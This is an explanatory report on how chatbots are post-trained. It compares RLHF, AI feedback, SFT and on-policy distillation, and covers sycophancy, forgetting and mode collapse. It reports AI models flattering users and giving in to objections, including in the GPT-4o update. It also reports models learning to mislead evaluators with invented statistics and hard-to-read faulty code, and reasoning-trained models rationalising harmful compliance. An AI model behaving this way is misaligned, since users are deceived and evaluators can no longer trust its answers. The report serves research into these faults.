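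The method begins with a chatbot that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. For example, when a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite it. The model points out that the plan invades the neighbour's privacy, and its new answer advises against it. The model produced four such revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts. SFT on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, teaches a pretrained model to give the better answer straight away.

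In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model receives them as a multiple-choice question, together with one of the principles. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The second model's probabilities for the two options become the label, so a close call gets a label near 50–50. These labels and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

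Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for harmlessness. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the raters who supplied the older labels did not. Some of the improvement probably came from better instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

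The AI judge did not prevent over-optimisation either. Models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts.

### The same pipeline with two judges

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a cleaner comparison at Google. They trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on a language model's labels for the same kind of data, then ran the same reinforcement learning against each. The judge was the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the model in training was the smallest. People compared the results:

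| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between the two kinds of feedback were not statistically significant. In a third task, people rated 88% of answers as harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT alone.

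The PaLM 2 judge had been trained with instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, so its labels were not simply a product of earlier RLHF. It agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between people, but the judge's figure covers only pairs on which the raters were confident.

The smallest PaLM 2's labels matched people's preferences only 63% of the time, yet people preferred the model trained on those labels to the SFT model 68% of the time. That rose to 74% when the smallest PaLM 2 scored answers directly during training, with no separate reward model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels was no better than using human labels alone.

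The models are old and the tasks fairly simple, but the experiment changes only the judge, which few comparisons in this field do. It is good evidence that the usual gains of RLHF don't depend on fresh human labels. It is weaker evidence about the faults of human judgment, because people also did the final scoring. If an AI judge and a human judge both rewarded a mistake that people overlook, the two models would still score the same.

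### What developers use now

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first used AI judges to replace human preference labels and now also use them to evaluate finished models and to grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a task. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer.

OpenAI described its own mixture in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It starts with SFT on answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI does not disclose how it weights these signals, or whether people or models judge qualities such as helpfulness.

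Anthropic's public descriptions are also brief, and they are compatible with almost any balance between human and AI judges. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean human judgments, AI judgments or both. For the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says that post-training aimed at the values in its constitution and that the training data included text generated by other models.

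Open developers reveal much more. The preference data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, a chat version without long reasoning, contain about 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers. Another 125,000 pairs each contain one answer from each of the two Qwen models used for Olmo 3 Think, with the larger model's answer always marked as better. A modern chat model can therefore be trained on preferences without any person comparing answers, and the faults of such a model are useful evidence about which faults human judges cause.

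### Sycophancy

The fault most often blamed on human approval is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

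To see whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 describe the answers using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But the raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

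The reward model for Claude 2 was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. It usually scored an answer that explained the user's misconception above one that persuasively agreed with the user, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Using the reward model to select the best of n answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but two kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been the only cause.

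Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, the reference model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. The formula for the RLHF optimum gives 54% agreement at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.5. Best-of-4 sampling also reaches 76%, because it corrects the user only when all four samples do. If the reference model agreed 1% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 would agree less than 3% of the time. If corrections scored higher than agreeing answers, the same optimisation would make the model less sycophantic.

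Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement in this way. For each of a set of prompts in which the user was wrong, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

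So optimisation amplifies whatever preference the reward contains, and reinforcement learning has no special role. In the theory, that preference comes from the raters because the theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them well. Real reward models can add errors that don't come from the raters.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that raters favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions, since they may share the mistake in the question. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects that kind of judgment.

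### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

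This episode is mainly evidence against quick ratings from people judging replies to their own messages, though it is often presented as evidence about RLHF in general. Another reward signal had been restraining the same behaviour, but OpenAI does not say who or what supplied it.

People also noticed the problem before the release, when some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

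### Sycophancy without human judges

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether sycophancy needs human judges. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3 Instruct switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed this rate little.

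Most of the increase came from the pairs written by the two Qwen models, the larger of which gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. DPO on their pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%.

The training data contain hardly any examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn of conversation. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and none of the replies in those pairs show sycophantic agreement. Olmo apparently learned to give in from small differences spread over many ordinary answers. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

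Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised it less than half as much. So the push away from rejected answers, which makes preference training effective, can also transfer unwanted traits.

No person judged these pairs, so by the swap test, sycophancy is not a fault specific to human feedback. The experiment can't rule out an earlier human influence, because the larger Qwen model had already been through post-training and might have become sycophantic through training on human preferences. But replacing human raters with a model, or with a rule that always prefers the bigger model's response, doesn't remove the problem.

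SFT can introduce it too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families and found that two behaviours have different origins. Base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But they mostly keep their answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Every post-trained model tested gave in to such objections more often than its base model. On the answers they had held most firmly, the base models almost never gave in, while the released models did between 6% and 52% of the time.

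This capitulation was strongest after SFT in Tülu 3, where DPO reduced it, but in Olmo 2 it grew with every stage. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that base models generally give in much less to misleading hints.

The data seem to explain why DPO helps in one case and hurts in another. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy also fell slightly after Tülu 3's DPO stage. When they kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

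### Wrong answers that persuade

Training on human approval can also reward answers that only look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with PPO to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They asked people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

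| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and argued for them more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness does not explain why they missed the faults.

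When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models solved more problems and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. Haste among the original raters can't be the whole explanation either, because the second reward model learned from people with no time limit.

The programming experiment used no human labels during training. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. In this report's terms, this is RLVR with a weak checker. The common cause is a reward that misses errors, whether the reward comes from a person, a reward model or a program.

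The models had this fault to a lesser degree after SFT alone. Before PPO, they had been trained with SFT on human-written answers or programs, and people already accepted 30% to 47% of their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues did not compare PPO with DPO or an AI judge on the same data. Training with either would probably teach the same tricks if the labels missed the same errors. An AI judge that can check every quotation against a long passage might do better than a person with three minutes, but developers would have to test that for each task.

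### What people still have to decide

A program can't determine which of two condolence letters is kinder. An AI judge can predict what people would think, but whether the prediction is right depends on what they actually think. Lee and colleagues needed human labels to find that their judge was right 78% of the time.

Written principles still require human judgment, but at an earlier point, when people choose them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose their 16 principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Anyone can read 16 sentences, which gives principles an advantage over tens of thousands of comparison labels whose combined meaning nobody can work out. But the few people who write the principles influence every judgment, and the judging model still has to interpret what they wrote.

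Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for rules and AI oversight that avoid raters' biases. That makes sense only if the AI judge is less biased than the raters, and the experiments with Olmo show that developers can't assume it is. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats an AI judge as an imperfect substitute for human opinion, and describes work on correcting many cheap AI labels with a small number of good human ones. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

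The quality of those human checks matters more than their number. Crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study became less reliable at choosing the truthful answer as the misconceptions got harder, and Wen's evaluators judged a model's answers less accurately after it was trained with RLHF, even though they were paid more for correct decisions. Asking more people to judge in the same hurry would mostly measure the same error more precisely. A few experts with enough time and access to the sources would be more useful, especially if they focused on answers that both an AI judge and ordinary users approve.

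## Forgetting and generalisation under supervised and reinforcement training

Teaching a chatbot one skill can damage others, and the new skill may fail if the task changes slightly. Many researchers believe that both problems are milder with reinforcement learning than with SFT. If they are right, the reinforcement learning step in RLHF would be worth keeping even where SFT teaches the target task equally well.

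Forgetting is a loss of ability on tasks outside the training data. Researchers measure it by testing a model on unrelated benchmarks before and after training. A fair comparison of training methods requires models that improved about equally on the new task, because a model that learned nothing would show no forgetting either. Out-of-distribution generalisation is performance on something the training data did not cover, such as a game with a changed rule, or science questions after training in maths. The two can be hard to separate, since a lower science score after maths training could count as forgetting or as poor generalisation.

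### A card game with a changed rule

The slogan for this debate comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new rule. A second task, street navigation, used compass directions in training and words like "left" and "slightly right" in the test. They also changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

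SFT and reinforcement learning used equal compute and started from the same model, which had already had some SFT. A program supplied the rewards. The scores below are success rates in per cent, measured per task except for navigation with new direction words, where they are measured per step.

| Test | Start | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
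| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards after training on black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT made the model worse in every test. A score of 1.3% is well below what random guessing among a few directions would give, so the model was probably still answering in compass points. Reinforcement learning helped in every test, but its gains in the card game with new values were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. The gain was about half a point with one attempt and six points with ten.

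When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without SFT first, every run failed because the model rambled and the scoring program could not find an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning also could not fix a model that had been through too much SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame much of SFT's poor generalisation on training prompts that never change. If every example uses the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still get every answer right. Varying the instructions during training let SFT models follow new ones, and adding worked reasoning helped them with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the team's benchmarks. But when Chu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on a single rule, performance did not collapse, so reinforcement learning still seems to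 depend less on varied training data.

A more recent comparison also favours reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a single task with six recipes and tested it on a wider set. All three recipes that included SFT lowered the model's score from its starting point, while all three that used only reinforcement learning raised it.

### Forgetting at similar gains

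Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They ran SFT and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings each and compared each method's best trade-offs, which answers the objection that one method was better tuned. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on six older benchmarks, whereas SFT reached similar scores only with substantial losses. The contrast was sharpest in maths, where DeepSeek R1 had written the SFT answers. On the chemistry task, larger models of up to 14 billion parameters did not improve the trade-off for SFT.

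In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in other models. Their three target tasks were following instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B for SFT, and GRPO with a program that checked answers for reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

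| Model and method | Countdown | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

Some of this forgetting may be a change in how the model responds more than a loss of ability. Llama's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval before training, and in 42.0% after GRPO on the game Countdown. After SFT on Countdown they won none, probably because the model had stopped writing ordinary replies.

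Both teams then looked for the cause. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each reward with a group average. Models trained with it usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differed in whether they trained on the model's own answers and whether they pushed the model away from wrong ones. The two that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting. SimPO, which pushes the model away from wrong answers but trains on a fixed dataset, behaved like SFT.

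One of the methods that forgot little amounts to SFT on the correct answers among the model's latest samples. The answers have to be recent. SFT still caused severe forgetting when Chen and colleagues generated them only once, from the starting model. It matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting, when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Semi-online DPO also worked with slightly old answers.

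### A distribution with two peaks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that outputs a single number instead of text. Three quarters of its outputs cluster around −3.5, which represents the model's old abilities, and the rest cluster around 0.5. Ideally, training would leave the larger cluster roughly in place, at −3.0, and move the smaller one to 3.5, which represents the new task.

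In the SFT version, all the training examples lie near 3.5. The small peak is closest to them, so training stretches it towards them and makes it larger. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the large peak shrinks.

In the reinforcement learning version, the model generates the numbers it trains on. Numbers from the large peak already fit the target fairly well, so training changes that peak little. Among numbers from the small peak, those further to the right fit better, so each update moves the peak a little to the right. By the time each version had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, SFT had lost 0.12 in overlap with the old peak and reinforcement learning had lost very little.

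The outcome depends on where the model starts. If the model has only one peak, training has to move it away from the old position to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning loses slightly more than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). Reinforcement learning also starts to cause forgetting if the new peak is far enough away.

SFT is at a disadvantage here because its data contain only the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that with such data, the best solution in a two-peaked model gives the old peak zero probability. If a fifth of the examples show the old behaviour, the old peak keeps exactly a fifth of the probability. In the same analysis, the reinforcement learning target already includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) therefore warns that the comparison depends on both the targets and the objectives.

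The example also has no prompts. In a language model, answers to arithmetic problems do not compete for probability with answers to requests to write a letter, because the prompts differ. Training on one affects the other only through shared parameters, so the two peaks are more an aid to intuition than an explanation.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a more general rule, that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. They call reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the starting model "RL's Razor".

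Their best evidence comes from a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. It outputs a digit, and any even digit is correct for an even image. Suppose that for an image of a 6, it initially assigns 12% probability to each even digit and 8% to each odd digit. Rewarding all even answers equally can raise each even digit to 20%, which is 0.51 nats from the starting model. An SFT dataset that labels every even image 0 trains the network towards 100% on 0, which is 2.12 nats away. Both solutions are perfectly accurate, but SFT has to move the network much further.

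The team then measured how much the network had forgotten about pictures of clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting, while none of their measures of parameter change explained more than 58%. They averaged the divergence over the starting model's answers, the reverse of the usual KL penalty, but the usual direction explained almost as much. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

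SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the perfect solution closest to the original model. SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. These results suggest that the algorithm has no special property, because SFT does equally well when trained on answers close to the model's own.

The rule has held up less well in other studies. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own earlier answers produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on another model's answers, but slightly more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another,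 each calculated from only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning retained more than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. KL divergence is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but the relationship doesn't seem to hold in general.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation makes it possible to apply the swap test to these findings. The student model learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model's probabilities for each token replace the reward model or checking program. Feedback on every token also carries far more information than one score for the whole answer.

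In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described a test on an assistant for the company's internal documents. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents damaged its ability to follow instructions. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for the retrained model on ordinary chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
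| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation restored most of the lost behaviour without removing the new knowledge. The lab also tried LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but the model learned less and still forgot. Even SFT on Qwen3-32B's own unaltered answers made that model worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that each batch differs a little from the model's average behaviour, so each update shifts the model slightly and the remaining answers no longer quite match what it would write. In on-policy distillation, the model instead writes new answers as it trains, and the teacher stays fixed.

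*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares on-policy distillation with GRPO while a model learns a new task, solving programming problems. The teacher is the same model with extra feedback in its prompt. On-policy distillation gave a better balance than GRPO between performance on the new task and on three older benchmarks. A model trained with SFT on the same teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more, so the teacher alone can't explain the benefit.

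*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) likewise found that an on-policy version beat an offline one when the model learned from demonstrations. The on-policy version needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, and some forgetting remained.

There is less evidence on generalisation. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, which started from a model already distilled by SFT. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a maths competition from 55.0% to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in a tenth of the computing time. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 61.3% after reinforcement learning and 63.3% after on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation can therefore match reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but these results do not include a test with a changed rule like the one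 Chu and colleagues ran.

On-policy distillation therefore appears to retain old abilities at least as well as reinforcement learning does. It still needs a good teacher, which may itself have been trained with reinforcement learning. Some versions also fail, as Nie's run with next-token probabilities alone did. Developers have nevertheless adopted it for large models. NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

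### When SFT catches up

Several studies from 2026 suggest that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little training or poor data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they found the usual pattern of better maths and worse instruction following. They then continued to eight passes. Many scores outside maths fell at first, then recovered and rose above the starting level:

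| Training data | Coding | Graduate science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long worked solutions | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same problems with short human-written solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long worked solutions | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The Countdown result is striking because SFT on the same game did so much damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that Ren and colleagues began with a base model, which had no chat training to lose. The solutions they trained on also included failed attempts and checks, habits that are useful in other subjects. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the long maths solutions, so the method depends on a capable base model.

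Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same base model, prompts and number of updates as SFT, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. But the total compute was not equal, and SFT had the advantage of training on a strong teacher's solutions.

Training on long worked solutions made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying it with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. A habit of working around obstacles can apparently generalise to working around refusals.

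*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and SFT with different amounts of SFT data. GRPO trained Qwen 2.5 7B on eight answers to each maths problem, whereas comparable SFT runs use one correct answer. GRPO raised the average score on 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem did worse. SFT came close to GRPO when trained on the same number of correct answers, about 39,000, and matched it when trained on the same total number of answers, including about 98,000 wrong ones. Larger datasets contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other subjects.

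SFT overtook GRPO when 90% of the SFT training answers came from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Producing that data required running reinforcement learning first. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that SFT could have learned it without that step.

The scores also mix reasoning with formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the starting model scored 9.2% and one of the SFT models 1.1%. Guessing should give about 10%, so the SFT model must often have failed to answer in a form that could be scored. The GRPO model scored 45.7%, and this gain alone accounts for three of its ten points of average improvement. Some of the generalisation Hou and colleagues measure is probably just the ability to finish an answer properly.

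Other methods also improve SFT by changing the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training examples for models that process images, and *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) uses sampling to bring outside answers closer to what the model would write. A poor match between teacher and student can worsen forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model of similar size. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) found that better matching reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

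### What carries over to RLHF

In the main experiments on forgetting, the reward came from a program that checked the answers, not from a reward model trained on human comparisons. RLHF also trains on the model's own recent answers, so it should have some of the same protection against forgetting, but probably less than RLVR because its reward comes from a learned model.

When a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, a model that always answers correctly cannot earn a higher reward, so it can stop changing near where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that reinforcement learning finds the perfect solution nearest the starting model assumes this kind of reward, along with conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. A reward model nearly always scores some answers higher than others, so training keeps pushing the model to change. The KL penalty, which made little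 difference in the experiments with checking programs, may therefore matter more in RLHF.

RLHF does cause forgetting. InstructGPT scored worse on public benchmarks, which researchers call the alignment tax. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that mixing pretraining text into RLHF substantially reduced this tax, much as old examples protect the old peak under SFT. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on chat prompts also made the model much worse at maths, even though it wrote all its own training answers.

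The SimPO result suggests that a model trained with offline DPO would forget more than one trained with RLHF on the same comparisons, but SimPO's rejected answers came from another model, and the only task was chemistry. A proper test would train models with RLHF, offline DPO and repeated SFT on best-of-n winners until people liked their answers equally, then compare what each model had forgotten.

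## Loss of variety and calibration

A model can keep its benchmark scores through post-training and still become less useful for writing stories or suggesting ideas, because it gives nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this mode collapse. The best-known early evidence of it came from a model that OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF, although many people blame RLHF for the problem.

### The text-davinci-002 mistake

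In 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's tuned versions of GPT-3. The post, now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally had a title ending in "due to RLHF". When janus asked "are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. It strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, while the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly. It also favoured the highest number when asked to report the roll of a fair die.

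The sameness was hard to undo. When janus rewrote part of the answer about bugs and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same closing sentence about each person having to decide. Raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, changed little at 1.4 and made the text incoherent at 1.9.

Several people then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used SFT on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike said those answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models were trained with RLHF, this model may have picked up the collapse from their answers through SFT, but OpenAI has not said how it trained the earlier models.

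In the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture followed up with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. They used both of janus's requests for a random integer, a reworded request, and two prompts that imitated a program about to print a random number, one in a Python session and the other on a command line. For each prompt, they measured the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly. The preference for 97 disappeared in the RLHF model, and no model had the lowest entropy on every prompt.

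They also reran a story prompt for which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly written that the narrator walked out. The original GPT-3 ended the story with someone leaving in six of ten attempts, but these used a temperature of 0.3, which reduces variety in any model.

This test was small, and commenters soon pointed out that both tuned models came from code-davinci-002, not the original GPT-3. When code-davinci-002 was used as the base model, it no longer clearly had the lowest entropy on any prompt. The researchers later acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF, and that over-optimised models also have low entropy. They still knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

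The writer Gwern objected that token entropy was the wrong thing for the Conjecture researchers to measure. One RLHF model had become known for ending every story with a wedding party. The individual words in those stories could still be quite unpredictable, so token entropy would look normal even though the ending was always the same. Gwern had also found text-davinci-003 much worse than text-davinci-002 at varying its poetry, and suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. One of the Conjecture researchers had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings, but gave up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

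### SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF on the same task

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a controlled comparison. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts with SFT, then either continued with PPO or used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries. To measure variety, they had models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared them in three ways:

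- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average distance between the summaries' embeddings
- how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other instead of implying each other, as judged by a classifier.

On the first two measures, 16 RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than 16 SFT summaries. The third showed no meaningful difference. The team also compared summaries of different posts, which should differ whatever the method. RLHF made these slightly more alike too, as if the model had settled into one style. Best-of-16 did not, so the reward model alone can't explain the similarity across posts. Kirk and colleagues did not report best-of-16's variety on a single post, so the reward could still explain the larger loss of variety there.

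With GPT-4 as judge, RLHF did improve quality over SFT, and so did best-of-16, both on inputs like the training data and on unfamiliar ones. Best-of-16 was better than RLHF at summaries, and RLHF was better at following instructions. When the test inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles, quality fell by about the same amount for all three methods. RLHF held up clearly better only on the hardest test, which used instructions with several linked steps.

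Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty lowered both variety and quality, although they had expected it to recover some variety by holding the model closer to its SFT starting point. They also found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit short texts. The clear loss of variety therefore appeared only in summaries, and the experiment included neither DPO nor the untuned base model.

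### Why the optimum is narrow

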